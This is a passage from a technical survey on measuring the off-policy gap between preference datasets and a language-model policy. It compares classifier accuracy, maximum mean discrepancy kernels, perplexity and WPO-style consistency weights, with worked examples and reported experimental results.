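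Sun, Yin and colleagues altered the texts and retrained the classifier to find out which features identify a model. For the four instruction-tuned models in the first row of the table, accuracy was 96.3% on the original texts, against 25% by chance. It was still 93.8% after they removed punctuation and formatting, and 88.9% after they also shuffled the words. Shuffling the letters reduced it to 38.6%. Most of the signal is therefore in which words a model uses. Among the commercial models, ChatGPT favoured "certainly" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to the text".

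Word choice can't be the only difference, because accuracy was still 92.2% after GPT-4o mini paraphrased every text and 92.7% after it translated them into Chinese. Even on one-paragraph summaries, accuracy was still 57.5%. The classifier did not depend much on the prompts either. Its accuracy was 92.4% when it was trained on one collection of prompts and tested on real user conversations from another, WildChat.

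### Why accuracy saturates

When the policy is a model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, much of a dataset like UltraFeedback comes from other model families, as in the first row of the table, so the test will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis. At 97% accuracy on 2,000 held-out responses, $z$ is 42. The accuracy is also so close to its ceiling that it would barely rise for a more distant dataset.

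We can see how this happens in a simple model. Suppose two sources differ in a number of independent habits, such as how often they use certain words. Each habit has a normally distributed score whose mean differs between the sources by 1.5 standard deviations. The table gives the best classifier's accuracy and the KL divergence in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

| Habits that differ | Best accuracy | KL divergence |
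|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 95% | 5.6 |
| 20 | 99.96% | 22.5 |
| 40 | 99.9999% | 45 |

Going from 20 habits to 40 doubles the KL divergence. On 2,000 held-out responses, the best classifier would make about one error with 20 habits and none with 40. The total variation distance is practically 1 in both cases, so a better classifier wouldn't help distinguish them. Real responses contain many such habits, and a longer response gives each more chances to appear.

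Accuracy can rank datasets whose sources are close to the policy, such as sibling models or earlier checkpoints. It also falls when the policy wrote part of the dataset. If a share $\delta$ of the responses comes from sources that never overlap with the policy, and the policy wrote the rest, the total variation distance is $\delta$. A half-and-half mixture then has a best possible accuracy of 75%. In such a case, the developer can use accuracy to estimate what share of the responses came from other sources, but not how far those responses are from the policy.

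Fine-tuning could also lower the accuracy. When Sun, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned base models of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. This suggests that fine-tuning a policy on the chosen responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues do, may move it close enough to its data for accuracy to be informative. However, the experiment compared two fine-tuned models with each other, not a model with the data it learned from.

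### Restricting the classifier or the text

A weaker classifier can avoid the ceiling. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) measures the gap between two sets of texts with a GPT-2 network cut down to two layers and trained from scratch. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random text from one set above a random text from the other. A simpler alternative is a linear classifier that uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs, which reached 83.7% on the four instruction-tuned models in the study by Sun, Yin and colleagues. In the same study, a classifier given only formatting, such as headings and bullet points, reached 77.7%.

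A restricted classifier still gives a valid lower bound, but the ranking then depends on which differences it can detect. Smith and colleagues found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dissimilar when they compared words, but similar when they used BERT, a network that represents words in context. A formatting classifier might place a dataset of plain-text answers far from a policy that often uses bullet points, even if the content were the same. With a small network, a low score may mean that the difference is small or that the network hasn't learned to detect it. The developer should therefore use the same network, number of examples and amount of training for every dataset.

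Controlling for length and formatting has much less effect. Accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when Sun, Yin and colleagues asked the four models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and was 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type. A developer can't send new instructions to whoever wrote a stored dataset, and would have to shorten the responses on both sides or strip their formatting. Summaries do bring accuracy well below its ceiling, but the test then compares a third model's account of the content. DPO trains on the original words, so a test that removes style also leaves out part of what the policy will learn.

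### Using log-odds instead of accuracy

The average log-odds have no upper limit. With correct probabilities, they would distinguish the 20-habit and 40-habit sources in the example above, which have KL divergences of 22.5 and 45 nats. But a classifier's probabilities become unreliable at these distances. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that above roughly 20 nats, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the density ratio poorly. They call this the density-chasm problem.

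The reason is that easily separated samples contain no borderline cases. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives the example of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means $m$ and $-m$. The true log-ratio is $2mx$. If every point from one sample lies to the right of every point from the other, a logistic classifier can always reduce its training loss by steepening its slope, so the slope grows without limit instead of settling at $2m$. In practice, the size of the log-odds depends on when the developer stops training or how strongly they penalise large weights. These settings could change which of two datasets ranks higher.

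More data helps very slowly. In an example from Rhodes and colleagues, exponentially larger samples reduced the error only linearly. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states that if a lower bound on the KL divergence holds with high confidence for any pair of distributions, it can't be expected to exceed the logarithm of the sample size. With 10,000 responses from each source, that limit is 9.2 nats. To certify 22.5 nats, the developer would need about 6 billion responses from each. For $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$, which averages over the policy's responses, *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves a similar limit even if the policy's distribution is fully known. Stronger assumptions about the distributions could allow larger bounds.

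Rhodes and colleagues avoid the chasm by building a chain of intermediate samples between the two sources. Neighbouring samples are hard to tell apart, so a classifier can estimate the density ratio between them well, and multiplying these ratios gives the ratio between the two sources. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that each classifier learns from one part of the chain but has to score examples from elsewhere, which can cause large errors. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but did not find it a problem in their experiments.

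Their method is also difficult to apply to text. For discrete data, it makes an intermediate example by joining the first part of one example to the rest of another. Joining two responses this way would often produce a passage that breaks off mid-thought, and a classifier could recognise the break instead of learning how the two sources differ.

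## What does maximum mean discrepancy measure?

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions without requiring a classifier. It uses a kernel, a function $k(y,y')$ that scores how similar two responses are. The developer compares the average similarity between two policy responses, between two dataset responses, and between one response from each source. If the two distributions are the same, these three averages are equal, apart from sampling error.

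Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the squared distance as

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Z,Z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Z)$$

where $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent responses from the policy, and $Z$ and $Z'$ are independent responses from the dataset.

Suppose the policy writes lists 70% of the time, prose 20% and refusals 10%, while the dataset has 30% lists, 60% prose and 10% refusals. Let the kernel be 1 if two responses are of the same type and 0 otherwise. Two policy responses match with probability $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.54$, two dataset responses with probability 0.46, and a policy response and a dataset response with probability 0.34. The squared MMD is $0.54 + 0.46 - 2 \times 0.34 = 0.32$.

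The choice of kernel determines which differences the MMD measures. Suppose the dataset has the policy's mix of types, but every answer in it is wrong and every policy answer is right. The squared MMD is 0 because the kernel does not depend on correctness. If the kernel is instead 1 only when two responses match in both type and correctness, no policy response matches any dataset response, and the squared MMD is $0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08$.

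### The largest difference in averages

The name comes from an equivalent definition:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \max_{\|f\| \le 1} \big(\mathbb{E} f(Y) - \mathbb{E} f(Z)\big)$$

Here $f$ gives each response a number, and MMD is the largest possible gap between the two sources' averages. The condition $\|f\| \le 1$ limits the size of $f$ and, for the usual kernels, forces it to be smooth, so similar responses get similar numbers. Total variation distance has the same form, but it allows any function with values between 0 and 1, however abruptly it changes.

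In the three-type example, the condition means that the squares of the three numbers add up to at most 1. The best choice is 0.71 for lists, −0.71 for prose and 0 for refusals. The average is then 0.35 under the policy and −0.21 under the dataset. The gap is 0.57, the square root of 0.32.

The best $f$ is called the witness function. Up to a constant, its value at a response $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,t) - \mathbb{E}\,k(Z,t)$$

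which is how much more similar $t$ is to the policy's responses than to the dataset's. A developer can compute this for every stored response and read those with the most negative values. If they are mostly long essays, length or form probably accounts for much of the gap. A single distance gives no such clue.

Gretton and colleagues illustrate the witness function with a normal and a Laplace distribution that have the same mean and variance. The function has one sign at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and the opposite sign in between, where the normal density is higher. They used a Gaussian kernel, which is characteristic, meaning that MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, MMD compares only means and variances, so it would be zero for this pair.

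### Estimating MMD and testing it

With $m$ policy responses $y_i$ and $n$ dataset responses $z_j$, the unbiased estimate replaces each expectation with an average over the samples:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i,y_j)}{m(m-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} k(z_i,z_j)}{n(n-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,z_j)}{mn}$$

The first two sums leave out each response's similarity to itself. Including it would overstate how similar responses from the same source are. In the three-type example, the estimated squared MMD between two batches of ten responses from the same policy would then average 0.092 instead of 0. The unbiased estimate can be negative when the true distance is small.

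To get a p-value, the developer repeatedly shuffles the source labels within each prompt and recomputes the estimate. The similarities don't depend on the labels, so the developer needs to compute them only once. Gao and colleagues usually drew both samples from the reference model 1,000 times instead, to see what values arise by chance. When they tried the permutation test, which shuffles the labels, it had similar power.

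### Comparing responses to the same prompt

MMD can miss a difference that depends on the prompt if its kernel compares only the responses. Suppose half the prompts ask for recipes and half for opinions. The policy gives recipes as lists and opinions as prose, while the dataset has the reverse. Both sets of responses are half lists and half prose, so the MMD between them is zero.

A product kernel avoids this by multiplying a similarity between prompts by a similarity between responses. Gao and colleagues set the prompt similarity to 1 for identical prompts and 0 otherwise, so only responses to the same prompt are compared. If every prompt is equally common, the resulting squared MMD is proportional to the average of the squared MMDs at the individual prompts. In the recipe example, the squared MMD at each prompt is 2, the largest value possible with a kernel between 0 and 1.

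This kernel requires at least two responses per prompt from each source, but a developer who tests only the chosen responses usually has one. Comparing the similarity between sources with the similarity within the policy's samples would still give a valid permutation test, but it can miss large gaps. If the policy writes half lists and half prose and the dataset contains only lists, both averages are 0.5, so their difference is zero even though the squared MMD is 0.5. A prompt kernel that gives some weight to similar prompts would supply the missing comparisons within the dataset, much as the nearest-neighbour test does.

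### Kernels for text

The simplest text kernel is 1 if two responses are identical and 0 otherwise. It can in principle detect any difference, but long responses almost never repeat exactly, so in practice it is almost always 0. The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel based on edit distance, the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The table shows how often each kernel detected a change to Llama-3 8B, with about ten responses to each of 25 prompts.

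| Kernel | Watermarked | Compressed to 4 bits | Compressed to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Edit distance | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| Exact match | 4% | 5% | 4% |

The tests allowed a 5% false alarm rate, so exact match did no better than guessing. The edit-distance kernel behaves much like exact match because it takes the exponential of minus the distance, which gives two responses 40 edits apart a similarity of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$.

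The Hamming kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. If one source writes "yes, agreed" and "no, sorry" equally often, and the other writes "yes, sorry" and "no, agreed" equally often, the Hamming MMD is zero. An extra word at the start also shifts every later token, so two nearly identical answers can look unrelated. The kernel pads short responses with a special token, and these padding tokens match one another. When chat responses differ greatly in length, length could therefore account for much of the measured gap.

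The all-substrings kernel counts the passages of every length that two texts share, wherever they appear. With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It was so slow to compute that Gao and colleagues ran 20 simulations with it instead of 100. As responses grew from 1 to 50 tokens, it kept its statistical power better than the exact-match kernel did, but the Hamming kernel kept its power best.

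The unit of comparison also affects detection. Switching from tokens to characters, to compare models with different tokenizers, reduced detection of the 4-bit Llama-3 8B from 93% to 38%. Using fifty responses per prompt instead of ten raised it to 100%. With preference data, the developer could keep tokens as the unit by tokenizing both sets of responses with the policy's tokenizer.

A sentence embedding represents a response's meaning as numbers. Two sentences that recommend the same treatment in a different word order would be close under most embeddings and far apart under the Hamming kernel. Rauba and colleagues chose embeddings for this reason. They warn that a negative result from their test rules out only shifts that show up in the similarity scores. An embedding kernel may therefore give a small distance between a dataset and a policy that differ greatly in wording, even though DPO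 trains on the wording.

### Bandwidth and high dimensions

The kernel used to compare embeddings is often Gaussian, $k(y,y') = \exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how close two responses must be to count as similar. At a distance of 1, the similarity is practically zero with a bandwidth of 0.1, 0.61 with a bandwidth of 1, and 0.995 with a bandwidth of 10.

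The estimated MMD goes to zero if the bandwidth is very small, because no two responses count as similar, or very large, because they all do. Gretton and colleagues compromise by using the median distance between all the responses, which they call a heuristic. *MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) uses the 25th percentile instead. It flags a model's false statements by measuring how the model's outputs change with temperature. With one set of features, derived from the model's attention patterns, a linear kernel had an AUC of 0.74 on Gemma-3-4B and a Gaussian kernel had 0.47. On Llama-3.2-3B, the linear kernel had 0.48 and the Gaussian kernel 0.62. Flagging false statements is a different task from measuring an off-policy gap, but these results show how much can depend on the kernel even when the features stay the same.

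MMD can also shrink toward zero in high-dimensional embeddings, even when the KL divergence stays the same. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) considers two normal distributions whose means are 1 apart in one dimension and equal in all the others. Their KL divergence is 0.5 however many dimensions there are. With a bandwidth equal to the square root of the number of dimensions, the paper's formula gives a squared MMD of about 0.0036 in 100 dimensions and 0.00037 in 1,000. Tests based on MMD lose power as a result. If the bandwidth grows more slowly, the distance shrinks exponentially.

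For normal distributions, the median rule increases the bandwidth with dimension at roughly the right rate. For Laplace distributions with a Laplace kernel, Reddi and colleagues found that it gave too small a bandwidth, and MMD again shrank exponentially. Some of the earlier experiments suggesting that power hardly falls with dimension had shifted the mean in every dimension, so the true difference also grew with dimension. For text, the loss of power probably depends on how many of the embedding's dimensions differ between the sources.

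### Why raw values are not comparable

Multiplying a kernel by 10 multiplies the squared MMD by 10 and leaves the p-value unchanged. A squared MMD of 0.3 from one kernel can therefore represent a smaller difference than 0.03 from another. Even when the kernel formula is the same, the median rule gives each dataset its own bandwidth, because a more distant dataset has a larger median distance. To compare datasets, the developer should use the same features, kernel and bandwidth for all of them.

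Papers also differ on whether they report MMD or its square. Gao and colleagues use "MMD" for the squared quantity, so their distance of 0.03 between Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo would be 0.17 under the definition above.

### Learning the kernel

The developer can train a kernel instead of choosing one by hand. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) use a neural network to turn each example into features and apply a Gaussian kernel to them. They multiply the result by a second Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, and mix in a little of that second kernel alone so that the test can still detect any difference if training goes badly. They train the network on one part of the data to maximise the squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximises the test's power, and run the test on the rest.

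Their test detected the difference between 400 real and 400 computer-generated images of handwritten digits 99.6% of the time. A test using a Gaussian kernel with a tuned bandwidth detected it 36% of the time, and one based on a classifier's accuracy 65% of the time. The advantage was smaller on particle-physics data, where the rates with 8,000 samples were 95%, 92% and 89%, respectively.

Classifier accuracy is also a form of MMD. If the kernel is 1/4 when the classifier assigns both responses to one fixed source, such as the dataset, and 0 otherwise, MMD equals the gap between accuracy and one half, so it can't exceed 0.5 and saturates exactly as accuracy does. If the kernel is the product of the two responses' log-odds, MMD is the difference between the sources' average log-odds.

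Preference datasets may be a hard case for learned kernels. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, trained deep kernels to separate human writing from the output of language models. When the machine text came from several models, the variance of MMD rose sharply and the test's power became unstable. They traced this to a term in the training objective that rewards the kernel for treating all the machine texts as similar, even though their styles differ. Leaving that term out during training made the results more stable. UltraFeedback mixes responses from 17 models, so a developer who trains a kernel on it could face the same problem.

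### Distances between language models

Gao and colleagues used the Hamming kernel to measure the distances between 13 instruction-tuned models, eight with open weights and five from OpenAI. Models from the same family were usually close together, even when their sizes differed. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 were near each other, for example, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview version of GPT-4 were not. The overall pattern broadly agrees with the classifier studies, which also found related models harder to tell apart.

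The test detected every swap between models from different families 100% of the time, so detection rates couldn't rank those pairs, but squared MMD could, at least roughly. For example, Phi-3 mini and OLMo 7B were both 0.04 from Llama-3 8B, slightly further than GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The test also detected small changes, such as 42 steps of fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples. It detected the fine-tuning sooner when those examples resembled the test prompts. In audits of 31 commercial versions of Llama models from nine companies, the test flagged 11 as different from Meta's released weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

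The distance correlated moderately with the size of the difference in accuracy between versions of a model, explaining about 39% of the variation on a set of programming problems. It did not show which version was better. The test flagged both Fireworks' and Groq's versions of Llama-3.1 8B, but Fireworks' version solved 68% of the problems and Groq's 26%, compared with 67% for the released weights at full precision. Some of the largest distances were between two versions that both failed almost every problem, one with faulty code and the other with nonsense.

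### Does MMD rank datasets better than a classifier?

MMD can avoid the ceiling that stops classifier accuracy from ranking distant datasets, if the kernel is broad enough. The table compares two datasets like those in the earlier example, one that differs from the policy by 1.5 standard deviations in 20 habits and one that differs by the same amount in 40. It gives each dataset's squared MMD from the policy for several kernels, with each response described by all 40 habits, scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

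| Kernel | 20 habits differ | 40 habits differ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (compares average features) | 45 | 90 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 9 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 3 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 1.1 |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 2 | 0.00059 | 0.00060 | 1.02 |

A bandwidth of 9, about the typical distance between two responses from the same source, separates the two datasets clearly. With a bandwidth of 2, the similarity between responses from different sources is tiny compared with the similarity within a source. The squared MMD is then almost entirely the sum of the two within-source averages, so a repetitive dataset could rank as more distant than a varied one that is actually further away.

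A kernel trained for power can have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues point out that their ideal kernel separates the two samples perfectly and would probably provide no signal for moving a model closer to its target. Training a new kernel for each dataset would also put each dataset's distance on a different scale. Learned kernels are therefore better for detecting a difference than for ranking datasets by distance.

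MMD is also easier to estimate than the KL divergence, where the sample size needed to guarantee an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the distance. Gretton and colleagues prove an error bound for the simple MMD estimate that includes self-similarities. With a kernel between 0 and 1 and 10,000 independent responses from each source, the bound puts this estimate within 0.08 of the true MMD at least 95% of the time, whatever the distributions. That is accurate enough to separate the two datasets in the table at a bandwidth of 9, where the unsquared distances are 0.54 and 0.72. At a bandwidth of 2, both distances are about 0.024, which is too close for the bound to separate them.

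For datasets far from the policy, a fixed, broad kernel is therefore a better choice than classifier accuracy. However, the developer has to choose which features the kernel compares, and that choice can reverse the ranking. In the three-type example, the dataset of wrong answers is closer to the policy than the dataset with more prose if the kernel compares types, but further away if it compares correctness. A classifier is still useful as a check because it can detect differences that nobody thought to include in the kernel.

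Maximum mean discrepancy can also take a lot of computation. With one stored response and one policy response for each of UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts, comparing every response with every other requires about 8 billion kernel similarities. Comparing only responses to the same prompt requires far fewer. With four responses from each source, there are 28 pairs per prompt, or about 1.8 million in all. Gretton and colleagues also give an estimate that uses each response only once, so the computation grows in proportion to the sample size. This estimate is noisier for the same data, but when data are plentiful it can reach a given error rate with less computation.

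## What do the policy's own probabilities show?

Classifier tests and MMD use the policy only as a source of samples. But the developer can compute how probable each stored response is under the policy. One pass through the model gives the probability of every token in it, without any sampling, classifier or kernel.

To allow for length, developers usually average the log-probability over the response's $|y|$ tokens:

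$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{-\ell(y)}$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the policy gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of one half. In *P²-DPO*, a model that answers questions about images wrote its own preference pairs. Under the reference policy, the chosen responses had a mean perplexity of 1.76 and the rejected ones 1.79, so the typical token had a probability of about 0.57. The researchers used perplexity to check fluency and dropped any pair in which either response reached 2.5.

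### Why perplexity is not a distance

It is tempting to treat high perplexity as a large off-policy gap. The KL divergence from the policy to the dataset shows what is missing:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] - H(\mu)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which the developer can estimate by averaging over the stored responses. The second, $H(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[-\log\mu(y \mid x)]$, is the entropy of the data source, which measures how varied its responses are. Suppose two datasets both have a cross-entropy of 100 nats per response. If the first source has an entropy of 95 nats and the second has an entropy of 40, their KL divergences are 5 and 60 nats. The policy's probabilities alone can't show this difference.

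Computing the entropy requires the source's probabilities. If one open-weight model wrote the whole dataset with known settings, the developer could load that model and estimate the KL divergence directly by averaging $\log\mu(y \mid x) - \log\pi(y \mid x)$ over the stored responses. Nobody can do this for a human writer, or for a commercial model whose owner doesn't reveal its probabilities. A few long responses per prompt are also far too few to estimate the entropy from samples. Reversing the KL divergence doesn't help, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$ requires the source's probabilities for the policy's responses.

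The developer can at least compare the stored responses with the policy's own samples. The difference in their average negative log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[-\log\pi] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\log\pi] = \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi) + H(\mu) - H(\pi)$$

This difference equals the KL divergence only if the source is exactly as varied as the policy. If the source is less varied, the difference can be zero or negative even though the distributions differ.

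Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, use a per-token version of this difference, $g$, for models that generate speech as a sequence of tokens. They convert $g$ to a score, $\min\{1, e^{-g}\}$, and state that the score does not measure distributional distance. Any response at least as probable per token as the policy's own sample scores 1, the maximum, so a score of 1 doesn't show that the response is on-policy.

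### The consistency weight

Average log-probability also depends on the prompt. A policy may be almost certain of the answer to a sum but spread its probability over thousands of ways to begin a poem. Its own poems would then look less on-policy than its own sums. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, found this kind of variation when they sampled a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback prompts. Their remedy was to divide each token's probability by the probability that a token sampled from the policy would have on average:

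$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\log\frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\sum_{v}\pi(v \mid x, y_{<j})^2}\right)$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose the policy has two options for the next token, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The denominator is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, so the likely token scores $0.7/0.58 = 1.21$ and the unlikely one $0.3/0.58 = 0.52$. The consistency weight is the geometric mean of these scores over the whole response.

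If the policy samples many such tokens, 70% of them score 1.21 and 30% score 0.52. The arithmetic mean is exactly 1, but the geometric mean is 0.94. The weight is therefore near but not exactly 1 for the policy's own text, and it can exceed 1 if the text contains more than the usual share of likely tokens.

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the weight to balance closeness to the policy against quality. It reports an average weight of 1.01 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses and 0.91 for Gemma-2-9B's. Responses from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.60 under Llama and 0.54 under Gemma.

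### Using the weight in DPO

Zhou and colleagues designed the weight for a training method called weighted preference optimization (WPO). They start by imagining sampling pairs of responses from the current policy indefinitely and keeping only the pairs that already appear in the preference dataset, with their labels. Each pair in the dataset would then turn up at a rate proportional to $\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)$, so weighting each pair by this product would have the same effect without any sampling.

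The product is tiny for long responses and varies enormously between pairs, so WPO uses the consistency weights instead. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by $w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)$, recomputes the weights as the policy changes, and treats them as constants when it takes the gradient. The multiplier is 0.81 when both responses have a weight of 0.9, and 0.25 when both have a weight of 0.5.

The experiments, published in June 2024, used a Mistral 7B model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The off-policy data were UltraFeedback pairs. The hybrid data drew on five responses per prompt from the starting model and one from GPT-4 Turbo, which also scored all six. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over five training runs.

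| Model and data | Before training | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, off-policy | 9.5% | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3, off-policy | 26.0% | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral, hybrid | 9.5% | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3, hybrid | 26.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |

The normalizer accounted for much of the gain. On off-policy data, Mistral scored 22.0% without it, and 23.0% when Zhou and colleagues divided by the probability of the most likely token instead. DPO's results fell sharply after two passes through the data, while WPO's stayed steady for five. Adding WPO's weights to three other preference losses raised their win rates by 0.4 to 6.2 points.

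Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting each pair by only one of its responses. Using only the rejected response's weight worked about as well as using both, but using only the chosen response's weight did worse than plain DPO in most settings. They concluded that being on-policy matters more for the rejected response than for the chosen one, which is another reason to measure chosen and rejected responses separately.

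On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, however, WPO's average score was lower than DPO's for both models and both kinds of data. The largest drop was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Llama-3 trained on hybrid data solved 66.7% with WPO and 75.1% with DPO. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that WPO doesn't fully close the gap with on-policy training.

### What the weight leaves out

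In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show that WPO's correction is incomplete. Correcting for the difference between the data's source $\mu$ and the policy $\pi$ requires weighting each response by the density ratio $\pi/\mu$. WPO weights by $\pi$ alone, which is correct only if $\mu$ gives every response the same probability.

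For example, suppose the source writes ten lists for every prose answer, while the policy writes the two equally often and gives each individual response the same probability. Weighting by $\pi$ keeps the ten-to-one ratio because every response gets the same weight. Weighting by $\pi/\mu$ counts each prose answer ten times as much as each list, so lists and prose get equal total weight, as they do under the policy. This requires knowing how often the source writes each response, which is also the information missing in the KL problem.

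Even when $\mu$ is known, the ratio can vary too much to use directly as a weight. Ackermann and colleagues trained on responses from their own starting model, so they could compute the ratio exactly and use it to retrain the reward model. In their language-model experiments, the ratios varied so much that the team raised them to the power 0.001. At that power, a response half a billion times as probable under the new policy as under the starting model gets a weight only 2% higher than one equally probable under both.

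### Later tests of WPO

Ackermann and colleagues also compared WPO with DPO in six setups. WPO was ahead in three, by 1.0 to 3.3 percentage points, and behind in the other three, by 0.3 to 3.1, although they describe it as a consistent improvement. The starting model had written all the responses, so the data initially sat close to the policy and the weights had little to correct. The result is therefore weak evidence about datasets like UltraFeedback.

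Wang and colleagues tested WPO on responses that a stronger model began and the policy finished. Llama-3 scored 37.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with WPO and 50.6% with DPO on data built the same way. They suggest WPO may have made Llama-3 forget earlier abilities. Gemma-2 did slightly better with WPO than with DPO, at 73.1% against 71.9%. WPO's advantage was larger on a dataset of Gemma-2's rewrites of the stronger model's answers, at 75.7% against 68.4%.

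In the speech experiments by Vu and colleagues, the chosen responses were recordings of people and the rejected ones came from the model being trained. The share of wrong words in transcripts of the generated speech rose from 3.87% before training to 4.59% after DPO and 4.81% after WPO. With the penalty strength $\beta$ reduced from 0.1 to 0.01, WPO did better than DPO (25.57% against 29.78%), but both were far worse than the model before training. The original gains depend on the model and the data, so a developer can't assume that reweighting by consistency will repair a given dataset.

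### Implicit preference strength

*P²-DPO* uses another likelihood-based score, implicit preference strength, to measure what it calls the policy gap. It compares three sets of pairs. In the off-policy set, RLHF-V, people corrected faulty model answers. In the other two sets, the model being trained wrote both responses. One of these sets is designed to improve the model's attention to detail, and the other its robustness to noisy images.

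| Preference pairs | Average strength | Standard deviation | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy (RLHF-V) | −58.52 | 147.08 | 68.3% |
| On-policy, attention to detail | 12.35 | 25.61 | 8.5% |
| On-policy, noisy images | 45.58 | 60.56 | 44.2% |

The paper gives no formula for the score. The closest quantity it defines is the log-probability margin between the two responses under the reference policy:

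$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) explains that such a margin is zero when the two responses are equally probable and $\log 2$ when the chosen one is twice as probable. If implicit preference strength is this margin, the chosen response in a pair at −58.52 is about $4\times10^{-26}$ times as probable as the rejected one.

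The margin measures whether the policy already ranks a pair of responses as the judge did, not how far the policy is from the data. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on every pair in RLHF-V would change the average margin from −58.52 to +58.52, but the responses would stay the same. The margin can also be zero for two extremely improbable responses and large for two ordinary samples from the policy.

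Length can also dominate the margin. At the typical token probability of 0.57 in *P²-DPO*, a chosen response about 104 tokens longer than the rejected one would have a margin of −58.5 even if both were equally fluent. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* warns that such margins can be heavy-tailed and sensitive to length and rare tokens. The table's large standard deviations fit that warning, as does its third row, where the average is strongly positive although nearly half the pairs are negative. The figures show that the policy usually gave the human corrections a lower probability than the answers they replaced, but not how far either lies from the policy's distribution.

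### Text that scores too well

Perplexity and the consistency weight rate each response by how probable it is. A dataset can therefore score well if it contains only the policy's most likely responses, even though a sample from the policy would also include less likely ones. The table uses the earlier example of a token with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, for a dataset made up of many such choices.

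| How the dataset chooses | Perplexity | Consistency weight | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the policy does (70% likely option) | 1.84 | 0.94 | 0 |
| At temperature 0.5 (84%) | 1.63 | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| Always the likely option | 1.43 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| Each option half the time | 2.18 | 0.79 | 0.09 |

The dataset that always uses the likely option has the best scores but the largest KL divergence from the policy. The dataset that varies more than the policy has the worst scores, although its KL divergence is about a quarter as large. For a response of 100 such tokens, the policy would generate the version with only likely options about once in $3\times10^{15}$ attempts. A dataset containing only that response would have a total variation distance of almost 1 from the policy.

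Real data show the same effect. Wang and colleagues took the first four tokens of each response from a stronger model and had Gemma-2 write the rest. Lowering Gemma-2's temperature from 0.8 to 0.5 raised the average consistency weight from 0.86 to 0.91, the same as for responses Gemma-2 wrote entirely at temperature 0.8. Wang and colleagues lowered the temperature to compensate for the stronger model's tokens, but the weight could not distinguish the two kinds of data by origin.

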